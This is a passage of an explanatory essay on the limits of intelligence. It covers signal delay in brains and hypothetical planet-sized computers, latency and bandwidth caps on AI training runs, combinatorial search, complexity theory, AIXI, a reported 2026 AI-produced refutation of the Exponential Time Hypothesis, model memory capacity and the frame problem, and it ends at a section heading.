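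Other findings make the limit look less fixed. Jon Kaas and his colleagues compared primate brains in 2007 and found that most neurons in the cortex are barely larger in species with larger brains. Scientific American puts the human brain at 100 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms, and reports that a rodent brain with as many would weigh 45 kilograms. A change in cell design therefore moved the limit a long way. Short connections also seem to help. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel's team found higher IQs in people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas, and Edward Bullmore's team found a similar pattern for working memory in 29 people. These are correlations, and do not show that faster signals would make a given person cleverer. Laughlin himself doubts that brains face a hard limit, and instead expects further investment to become less and less worthwhile.

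### Computers the size of planets

Engineers could use faster signals than nerves do, and Sandberg asked how large a thinking machine could then become. He described three hypothetical computers. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the 9,760 kilometres at which its own weight would break the bonds between its atoms. Uranos is a swarm of machines around a star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Chronos is a 100-kilometre ball of quark matter, which is denser than an atomic nucleus, and nobody knows whether such matter could store information.

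| | Typical distance | Elementary step | Steps per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm | 10⁻³ s | 10 |
| Nanosecond computer | 3 m | 10⁻⁹ s | 10 |
| Nanosecond computer | 300 km | 10⁻⁹ s | 1 million |
| Zeus | 12,000 km | 10⁻¹² s | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Uranos | 200 million km | 10⁻¹² s | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chronos | 100 km | about 10⁻²⁴ s | 3 × 10²⁰ |

Chronos is much smaller than Zeus, but its parts are so much faster that they complete more steps while a signal travels between them. At any size, speeding up the parts increases the signal delay measured in steps.

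Sandberg deals with this by dividing the machine into nodes 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in one of Zeus's steps. Each node can then work as a single unit, with a ratio of 1, but it goes through about 40 billion steps while it waits for a message from a typical distant node. Each node has about 100 links, nearly all of them to its neighbours and on average one to somewhere remote. Even these few long links take up over 2,000 times as much room as the nodes. The nodes form a layer only 1,350 metres thick on the surface, and the cable fills the planet-sized interior. The human brain has a similar layout, with grey matter on the outside and much of its white matter inside.

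The nodes could not think in sync, but Sandberg argues that they could still form one mind. In people, fast local circuits handle most of perception and movement, and slower systems intervene when needed. The brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, yet people experience their actions as immediate. Sandberg conjectures that a larger mind could have many more such levels, each slower than the one below. He calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the width of the Earth, before the speed of light began to slow it down.

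### The largest training run that fits into three months

AI developers face the same problem when they spread a training run over many chips. The chips process a batch of text, work out how to adjust the model's parameters, and apply the adjustment before they begin the next batch. Within each update, the data must pass through the model's layers in order and then in reverse. Many chips can share the work of one layer or one batch, but they have to exchange results before the next step starts.

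Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out how large a training run can become before these delays stop it. They assume that one matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a layer, takes at least 9 microseconds however many chips share it. About half of this is overhead inside the chip, which they measured, and the rest is the network. For a model with 100 layers, the cap then follows in five steps:

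1. Each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so an update takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months are about 7.8 million seconds, which is enough for 2.2 billion updates.
3. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can read at most 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. A widely used rule, the Chinchilla scaling law, recommends 20 training tokens per parameter, so the model can have at most 430 trillion parameters.
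5. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of roughly 2 × 10³¹ operations.

The number of chips appears nowhere in this calculation. A developer could double the cluster without making the largest possible run any larger. The cap grows with the square of

(batch size × duration) ÷ (number of layers × latency)

so doubling the batch size or the duration would quadruple it, as would halving the latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that better connections could cut latency about tenfold, which would raise the cap a hundredfold.

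Bandwidth becomes a problem before latency does. They estimate that a three-month run on NVIDIA's H100 chips starts to waste a significant share of its computing power at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, because the chips wait for data. Developers can get past that point by buying more chips, though each one adds less than the last. At the growth rate of 2024, they expected training runs to reach 10²⁸ operations in about three years and the latency limit in about seven. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* forecast that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, a hundredth of the latency limit, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Money could run out before the latency limit is reached, since a run of only 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

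The least certain number in the derivation is the batch size. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of how to adjust the parameters, but beyond a certain size the extra precision hardly helps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used 4 million tokens and stressed that researchers knew little about how much larger batches could get. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since used batches of up to 63 million tokens for its V3 model, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Changing only the batch size in the formula from 4 million to 63 million tokens raises the cap about 250-fold.

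The same article extrapolates from newer research to a useful batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a very large training run. With 100 layers and the same latency, the cap would then be about 2 × 10³⁶ operations. A year of the world's energy could not power that many, even on the best possible conventional chips. The batch size is far larger than any that developers are known to have used, but if the extrapolation is even roughly right, energy will stop the growth of training runs before latency does.

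### Training across several sites

Power shortages have pushed developers away from compact systems. A single site often cannot get enough electricity for all the chips they want to use, so they connect several buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites xAI's Grok 3 as a model trained in one place and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model that a single company trained across many. According to *Multicluster training*, OpenAI confirmed that it had used several clusters for GPT-4.5.

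Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips across several. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta arranges the work. Chips that split a single multiplication between them exchange data constantly, so Meta keeps them within one zone of a building. Chips that handle successive groups of layers communicate less and can be in different zones. Meta divides only the batch of training text between buildings. Each building processes its share and then combines its adjustments to the model with those of the others, and much of this exchange can happen while the chips are still calculating.

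Only 11.3% of Meta's network traffic travels between buildings. Almost all messages arrive within 40 microseconds inside a building and 85 microseconds between buildings. The company now wants to link regions more than 200 kilometres apart, where delays can reach several milliseconds. In tests and simulations, Li and colleagues found layouts that made training up to 65% faster than Meta's existing one, so part of the slowdown from distance comes from layouts that engineers can improve.

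Epoch AI analysed a more extreme case, in which a 10-gigawatt training run is divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Light in fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes 24 milliseconds to cross the network. Sending the adjustments for a model of 72 trillion parameters brings the total to about 220 milliseconds. Each batch takes 4.8 seconds to process, so even if the chips stood idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

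Most of those 220 milliseconds are due to the volume of data, and adding cable can shorten that part of the delay. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres, excluding chips, but the links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. The 23 sites are hypothetical, although NVIDIA has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart and Microsoft is building a network to train across regions. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites while they can get the power, because long links add points of failure and need permits in many places.

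Training over the ordinary internet is much harder. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits per second. At that speed, sending one set of 16-bit adjustments for a model of only a billion parameters would take over four minutes. The article describes such projects as technically feasible at the scale of leading models, but unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

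### What delay limits

The sites in Epoch AI's network need one another's results only once every 4.8 seconds, and a signal crosses the network in half a percent of that time. Measured in nanosecond steps, the network has a ratio of 24 million, which would seem to rule out useful cooperation if the parts had to agree at every step, as the size argument assumes. If designers can let the parts work alone for longer, the system can be larger in the same proportion.

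Many tasks can be divided among distant groups of chips, which can test different drug molecules or attempt different proofs and send back only their results. Dividing the tasks and merging the results adds work. Distant parts are of little use for a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last. A compact machine would finish the chain sooner, and a planet-sized computer may be no faster at it than one of its own nodes.

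Delay also mainly limits how often a whole system can reach agreement. It limits what the system can achieve only when there is a deadline. Animals face deadlines, because a brain that takes ten seconds to recognise a predator is too slow to be useful, however good its judgement. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cap likewise applies to a three-month run, and a six-month run could be four times as large. Sandberg's figure of 30,000 kilometres is for a mind that acts as a whole within about a tenth of a second. A mind that needed to do so only once a day could be larger than the orbit of Pluto.

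## Combinatorial growth and problems that are hard to compute

Some problems would still be hard for a computer with abundant energy and no signal delay, because their possible answers multiply faster than it can check them. Suppose a host is choosing guests from a list of acquaintances, some of whom will come only if certain others do, or don't. Each acquaintance is a yes/no variable, so ten allow 1,024 guest lists, twenty allow about a million, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is combinatorial growth, and it is faster than any fixed power of the number of acquaintances. Trying every possible list is an exponential search, because each extra person doubles the work.

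Faster machines help little. The table shows how many variables a machine could handle in a year if it checked every combination of their values and each check took one operation.

| Machine | Checks per second | Variables exhausted in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary processor | 10⁹ | 54 |
| A large AI cluster | 10²¹ | 94 |
| One kilogram of matter at Lloyd's limit | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 193 |
| The mass of the Earth at the same limit | 3 × 10⁷⁵ | 275 |

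Going from the cluster to the one-kilogram computer multiplies the speed by 5 × 10²⁹ but adds only 99 variables to the largest problem that can be searched. If intelligence consists largely of such searches, even enormous growth in computing power would make a machine only slightly more capable.

Better methods can help more than better machines. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether any setting of a group of yes/no variables meets every condition on a list. In 3-SAT each condition involves three variables, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Cara stays away". Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ checks. In 2011 Timon Hertli proved that a method published in 1998 by Ramamohan Paturi and three colleagues needs only about 1.308ⁿ steps. Ignoring smaller factors, this method would let the cluster handle 244 variables instead of 94, a bigger gain than replacing the cluster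 with the kilogram. The growth is still exponential, so each doubling of computing power adds only two or three variables.

### Hard problems and impossible ones

Computer scientists count a problem as efficiently solvable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. They call the class of such problems P. Sorting a list is in P, and so is finding the fastest road between two towns. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. SAT is in NP because anyone can quickly check a proposed guest list against the conditions. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most experts believe that NP also contains problems outside P, which they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

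In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that a computer can efficiently translate any problem in NP into SAT. An efficient method for SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently. Problems with this property are called NP-hard, and thousands are now known, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method gives exact answers to every case of an NP-hard problem, though many cases may still be easy.

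Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case of them, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

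Undecidability is a limit of intelligence itself, in Ord's terms. The computer scientist Toby Walsh used it in 2016 as one of six arguments against runaway AI progress, observing that better performance never makes an undecidable problem decidable. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, agrees but replies that a machine can be superintelligent without deciding such problems, because there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Turing's proof also doesn't rule out settling individual cases, and programmers routinely prove that a particular program will stop.

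Yampolskiy is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers avoid most limits of complexity. For blind search, the best quantum method needs about the square root of the number of checks a classical computer needs. A quantum computer running at 10²¹ steps a second, far faster than any existing one, could search about 190 variables in a year, compared with 94 for a classical computer at the same speed.

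### AIXI, the ideal agent

AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, runs into both obstacles. At each moment it would do the following:

1. Find every program that, given the agent's past actions, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received. Each is a possible explanation of the world.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), the same weighting as in the universal intelligence score.
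3. Use the weighted programs to predict the total reward from every possible plan, up to some horizon. A plan includes the best reaction to each observation that might come next.
4. Take the first action of the best plan, see what happens, and start again.

In symbols, the action at step k is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where m is the horizon, each e is an observation together with its reward r, and q runs over the programs of length ℓ(q) that would answer the actions a₁ to aₘ with e₁ to eₘ. The alternating maxima and sums are the planning, and the last sum is the learning.

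No computer can carry out these steps. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and some will run forever without producing the next observation. Turing's result implies that no general method can identify all the programs that do this.

Hutter therefore also described a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Every program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl uses only programs that it has proved never overestimate, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It does at least as well as any program that meets these conditions, but each decision takes time proportional to t × 2ˡ.

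With l = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs, so a cluster that spent one operation on each would need 40 years per decision. A hundred bits is only about 12 characters of text. *1K ZX Chess*, an early 1980s game famous for its tiny size, was 672 bytes, or 5,376 bits. No physically possible computer could complete a search that had to reach programs of that length.

This much computation is needed when programs are tried blindly, as in Özkural's measure of learning, but practical learners work differently. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues replaced the set of all programs with a restricted family of predictors, and the exhaustive planning with random sampling. Their agent learnt noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a partly hidden version of *Pac-Man* from experience alone. These achievements are modest, but they show that rough approximations to an unreachable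 ideal can still work.

Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence. They list as an open question which kinds of problem allow good approximations to it. But AIXI is optimal only relative to its starting assumptions about which worlds are likely. Those assumptions depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unfortunate choice of language can lead AIXI to follow a bad policy indefinitely.

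### Is learning a human-like mind intractable?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues made a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argued that no practical method can produce a human-like mind by learning from data, and that the AI systems built in the near future will be "decoys" at best. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method she likes, and set out to prove that she would still fail. Their argument has five premises:

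1. Human behaviour is a probability distribution over pairs of situations and responses, and the learner can draw examples from it.
2. The learner succeeds if it finds a program, no longer than a given size, that responds as a human might more often than chance would, by a margin that isn't negligible.
3. A method is practical only if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the situations.
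4. A method that met these conditions could also solve an NP-hard problem.
5. No efficient method can solve NP-hard problems, even if it may make random choices.

The argument relies most on its fourth premise, which draws on a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara about how hard it is to learn programs. It is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of data, one in which a short program reproduces every response and one in which no short program does better than chance. Dr Ingenia's method would make this easy. She could run it on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples, and if the program beat chance, the data would have to be of the first kind.

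The second premise sets a low bar, since a system that only slightly beat chance would hardly count as a human-like mind. The fifth is a standard assumption. But Michael Guerzhoy objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed. To solve Hirahara's problem, the method would have to work on whatever distribution the problem supplied, including ones built to be hard to learn, whereas Dr Ingenia has to learn only the distribution that people produce.

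This objection seems to refute the proof as it stands. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same steps would "prove" that no practical method can learn to imitate a thermostat. In fact, thermostats are easy to imitate because their behaviour is nothing like Hirahara's hardest cases.

Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. First, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour contains the hard cases. Second, every real learning system has inductive biases (built-in preferences for some patterns over others), and a proof would have to show that none of these biases fits human behaviour. Neither barrier shows that learning a human-like mind is easy. Evolution and upbringing do produce such minds, but they had billions of years of trial and error to build on. The proof doesn't establish how much data and computing a machine would need,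 but experiments can help to answer that question.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems raise the same issue about assumptions. They show that all methods perform equally well on unseen cases when performance is averaged over all possible problems, with each problem weighted equally. David Wolpert published a theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997.

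Suppose, for example, that a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and must predict the third. Any rule it uses, whether it predicts that the second digit will repeat or that it will change, is right for exactly four of the eight possible strings, because each pair of opening digits is followed by a 0 in one string and a 1 in another.

This would mean that general intelligence is impossible, or that no mind can be better than another overall, only if the world were equally likely to present any problem, though people sometimes draw those conclusions without that condition. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign a yes or no to each combination of 20 yes/no variables, and fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 of them has a description shorter than a thousand bits. Nearly the whole average therefore comes from patternless noise, on which nobody could do well. Physical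 laws, languages and faces have patterns, and a learner that expects patterns has an advantage wherever they exist.

The theorems show that a learner needs some assumption about its world. AIXI's preference for short programs is one such assumption. People also rely on assumptions when they learn, so the theorems give no reason to think that human minds are close to the best possible.

### Why hardness may not matter much

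Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014) collects the replies to arguments from computational hardness. It answers the claim that AI will accomplish little more than people do because both face the same steep rise in difficulty. Branwen argued that this follows only if the tasks that matter really belong to the hard classes, the cases that come up are near the worst, approximate answers are useless, and small improvements bring small rewards.

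Modern SAT solvers show that typical cases can be far easier than the worst. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to prove that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue gives the same colour to some three numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. There are 2^7,825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits, but the solver took only about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof was 200 terabytes long. When a solver of this type reaches a dead end, it identifies the few choices that caused the conflict and adds a condition forbidding that combination, which often rules out a vast number of others at once.

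Approximation also works for route planning. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest possible. The number of possible tours has over 386,000 digits. Nobody has proved which tour is shortest for a map of 1,904,711 towns and other places around the world, but Keld Helsgaun has found one at most 0.05% longer than the shortest. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from shortening its route by 0.05%.

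The human brain is a physical system and has no known way around NP-hardness either. People cope by using rules of thumb, accepting imperfect answers and leaving some problems alone, and machines can do the same. If hardness proofs put a low ceiling on AI, they would put the same ceiling on people. The proofs don't show how far below that ceiling people or machines are.

Gwern also stresses that a small advantage on each task can greatly affect the outcome. If games are independent, a player who wins 55% of them wins a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time and a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9% of the time. Traders, armies and companies also compete repeatedly, and a winner can often invest the gains from one round in the next. A million times more computing power may let an exhaustive search handle only 20 more variables, but that could still decide a contest against someone without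 that capacity.

These replies have limits. For random 3-SAT problems with about 4.27 conditions per variable, even good solvers have trouble proving that no solution exists when there are more than several hundred variables. Cryptographers deliberately design problems whose typical cases are hard. Trying every 128-bit key at 10²¹ keys a second would take 11 billion years, and if the cipher is sound, even a more intelligent attacker has no known way to shorten this much. In practice, attackers steal the key, trick its owner or find a mistake in the software, so the premise that nothing can substitute for the scarce quantity often fails.

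So Gwern's argument shows that computational hardness doesn't imply weak AI, but it doesn't establish that AI will be strong. Some valuable tasks may be more like code-breaking than route planning, and we can't identify those tasks in advance from complexity theory alone.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a more exact assumption than P ≠ NP. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If ETH is true, better algorithms may still shrink the exponent, as they did in going from 2ⁿ to 1.308ⁿ steps, but they can never bring it below cn. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger.

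On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that AI models had refuted it. Each company presented an algorithm that not only decides whether a 3-SAT problem has a solution but also counts the solutions, in time

2^O(n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

The O hides a constant factor. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which ETH forbids, but it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the fraction is 1 for 65,536 variables and still ½ for 2²⁵⁶ variables, which is roughly a thousandth of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

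Anthropic's algorithm turns the count into a large sum over a network in which every node is linked to every other. It rewrites the sum as many simpler sums with plus and minus signs, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the procedure on the smaller network. Each repetition reduces the computation per link by a constant factor.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that no human reviewer had certified either proof by late November. Both companies had used Lean, software that checks every logical step of a formal proof. Lean does not check whether the theorem in the file is the one in the paper. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound that would still refute ETH. Only AI models had compared Anthropic's Lean proof with its paper. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT were leading a review of OpenAI's result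 but had not given a verdict.

The refutation still looks very likely to be right. Any error would probably be in the formal statements, which are short enough for people to read, or in how well they match the papers. Volunteers have read the statements and filled in some of the missing steps. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that ETH was "toast". He also pointed to simplified proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. Some caution is still reasonable, because László Babai's well-known algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error, which Babai then repaired.

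If the result holds, it doesn't affect the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and every problem on the list is still NP-hard. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the speed-up would carry over to some problems, such as finding the largest set of people in a network who don't know one another. It apparently would not carry over to problems that require the chosen people to form a connected group, because describing the connections takes extra variables.

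Much of the theory built on ETH also survives in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. In its 3-SAT form, this hypothesis rules out any algorithm that runs in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero, which would be far faster than the new algorithms.

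Brunner and colleagues show how such a bound carries over to other problems. If translating a 3-SAT problem of size s into another problem produces an instance of size s², as it does for some puzzles on flat maps, then an instance of size N needs nearly 2^√N steps. Under ETH, the same reasoning gave almost the same bound. Even if the newer hypothesis is false, little might change in practice. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute it but would still need about 2^871,000 steps for a million variables.

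The algorithms announced so far will not solve any practical problem faster. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, Majdoddin (2026) estimates how many variables a problem would need before Anthropic's method became faster than the best older ones. For general 3-SAT, the number is about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²), and improvements lower it to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm of the same general design could be faster than the older ones below about 2^6,000 variables, compared with about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

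For arguments about ceilings, the episode matters mainly as a warning about unproved assumptions. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof does not rely on ETH, so the refutation does not affect it. The improvement from 2ⁿ to 1.308ⁿ came from people's ideas, and the newest improvement apparently came from a machine's. These improvements seem to count against Yampolskiy's earlier argument that, if P ≠ NP, better solutions to certain hard problems would have to come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence.

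## Organising and retrieving knowledge

Knowledge can replace a great deal of search, but only if the right piece can be retrieved when it is needed. A doctor who has read about a rare disease is no better off if they don't remember the article when seeing a patient who has it. This suggests another possible ceiling. As a system learns more, organising what it knows might take more and more effort, until extra facts no longer made it more capable.

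The argument conflates four tasks whose demands on time or space grow at very different rates. Storing facts takes space in proportion to their number. Finding a known item takes few steps. In a sorted index of a million facts, comparing the item with the middle entry rules out half of them, and repeating this on the remainder finds any item in about 20 comparisons. Judging which facts are relevant takes more computation, because the searcher doesn't know which entry to look for and may have to consider every fact, and combining facts takes the most.

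| Task | A million facts | A billion facts |
|---|---|---|
| Storing them, at 50 bits each | 5 × 10⁷ bits | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits |
| Finding a known item in a sorted index | 20 comparisons | 30 comparisons |
| Checking each fact for relevance | 10⁶ checks | 10⁹ checks |
| Checking every pair | 5 × 10¹¹ checks | 5 × 10¹⁷ checks |
| Checking every triple | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ checks | 1.7 × 10²⁶ checks |

Suppose a language model with 100 billion parameters reads 100 tokens to judge each combination of facts, which takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations. A cluster running at 10²¹ operations a second could judge every pair from a million facts in under three hours, but would need over a century to judge every triple. If a useful combination could be any size, the number of combinations to search would grow exponentially with the number of facts.

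Good organisation avoids most of the work of comparing every pair of facts. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that papers on Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood flow to the fingers, reported unusually thick blood, while other papers reported that fish oil thins the blood. Hardly anyone had connected the two findings, and he suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small trial later found that it helped some patients. Swanson had followed a shared term from one set of papers to the other. If each of a million facts shares a term with 100 others, there are only 50 million linked pairs, a ten-thousandth of all possible pairs. This method misses any pair that has no term in common.

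### How much a model can store

A language model holds what it has learnt in its parameters, not in a sorted index. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts fit. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Because the choices were random, they could calculate that the facts contained about 48 bits of information per person, not counting the name. They trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people, then worked out how many bits each model must hold to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did.

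Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Junk in the training text also reduced the model's capacity for useful facts. When junk made up seven-eighths of the text and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity fell twentyfold. Putting a special marker in front of useful passages reduced the loss to twofold, because the model learnt which passages were worth storing.

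At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than enough to hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They didn't measure that knowledge, and their estimate comes to less than 0.7 bits per word of text. Storing the text word for word would take several times as many bits.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead of biographies. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the team added more strings, the amount stored rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the test to random labels and found about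 0.8 bits per parameter, but cautions that this is what its models stored, not the most they could have stored. The exact number therefore depends on the model, the training and the kind of data.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised it until their capacity was full and then began to rely on general patterns. Larger models must rely on these patterns because their training data far exceeds their capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 can store about 29 billion bits, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. A shortage of storage can thus push a model to learn general patterns that are useful on new problems.

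Each parameter can store only a fixed amount of knowledge, but developers can add more parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the database behind much of Wikipedia. Storing knowledge outside the model is cheaper. One 20-terabyte hard drive holds as many bits as 80 trillion parameters would at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate.

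### Could a simple program learn everything?

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a limit on how simple a program could be if it could discover any pattern from data. Patterns take less room to store than facts, which is a reason to hope that such a program could be short. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos popularised the idea of a short program of this kind in 2015 under the name "master algorithm".

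Legg considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor has learnt a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. Even with unlimited time, memory and data, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof resembles Turing's:

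1. Take any predictor, and write a second program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its prediction.
2. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong.
3. The second program is just the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
4. A predictor much simpler than n would therefore fail on some sequence simpler than n.

This rules out a short master algorithm for all sequences up to a high complexity. However, the same paper shows that one short program can learn every sequence whose first n digits a computer can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large. The sequences that require a complex predictor are so slow to compute that nobody could generate much of them. If the patterns in our world are quicker to compute than that, Legg's theorem doesn't prevent a simple program from learning them all eventually.

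"Eventually" could be a very long time. To predict the next digit after seeing 50, Legg's short program runs every program of up to 50 bits for 2⁵¹ steps each. That takes 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total, or 160 years on the cluster. He also notes that the theorem still holds if complexity includes computing time, so any predictor fails on some sequence that takes hardly longer to generate than the predictor takes to make its predictions.

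A practical learner therefore needs either enormous computing time or a lot of built-in information. A trained language model has plenty of built-in information. Seven billion 16-bit parameters hold about 10¹¹ bits, which training fills from data, so a developer doesn't have to write them by hand. The theorem allows larger models to learn more, but it doesn't show that a trained model comes close to the best predictor of its size.

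Legg also showed that, beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, it is impossible to prove within a given formal system that a particular program learns every sequence up to that complexity, even though such programs exist. He concluded that the search for very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental, which is how developers of language models already work.

### The frame problem

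A system that has learnt a great deal still has to work out which parts of its knowledge matter now. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met this difficulty in 1969 when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. If a robot paints a door, its program must record that the door has changed colour. It must also conclude that the door hasn't moved and the lamp is still on, but these conclusions don't follow from logic alone. The need to state everything that doesn't change is known as the frame problem, and with 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 such statements.

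Logicians, including Murray Shanahan, later found compact solutions to this version. For each fact, the programmer lists the actions that change it, then adds a general rule that nothing else changes it. About 1,000 statements are then enough.

Philosophers saw a harder problem behind this one, which is how a mind can find the relevant knowledge without checking everything it knows. In 1984 Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still listing thousands of things to ignore when its bomb explodes.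 Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty was deep because almost any belief might bear on any other, so a mind couldn't rely on a fixed filing system to find the relevant ones.

Language models avoid the third robot's problem because they don't examine irrelevant facts one by one. They learn from text written by people who mostly mentioned what mattered. In such text, a bomb on a wagon usually matters much more than the colour of the walls. The trained model uses about the same amount of computation for each token however many facts its parameters store. Most of the computation needed to judge relevance is done during training rather than when the model acts.

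This isn't a general solution, because a model may go wrong when a usually trivial detail turns out to be decisive, or when the relevant sentence is buried in a long document. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) restates the frame problem in ordinary language so that researchers can test models on it. Such a test can measure how often a model picks out what matters, but a high score wouldn't prove that it always will. People aren't guaranteed to either, so the frame problem gives no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

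### Searching with vectors

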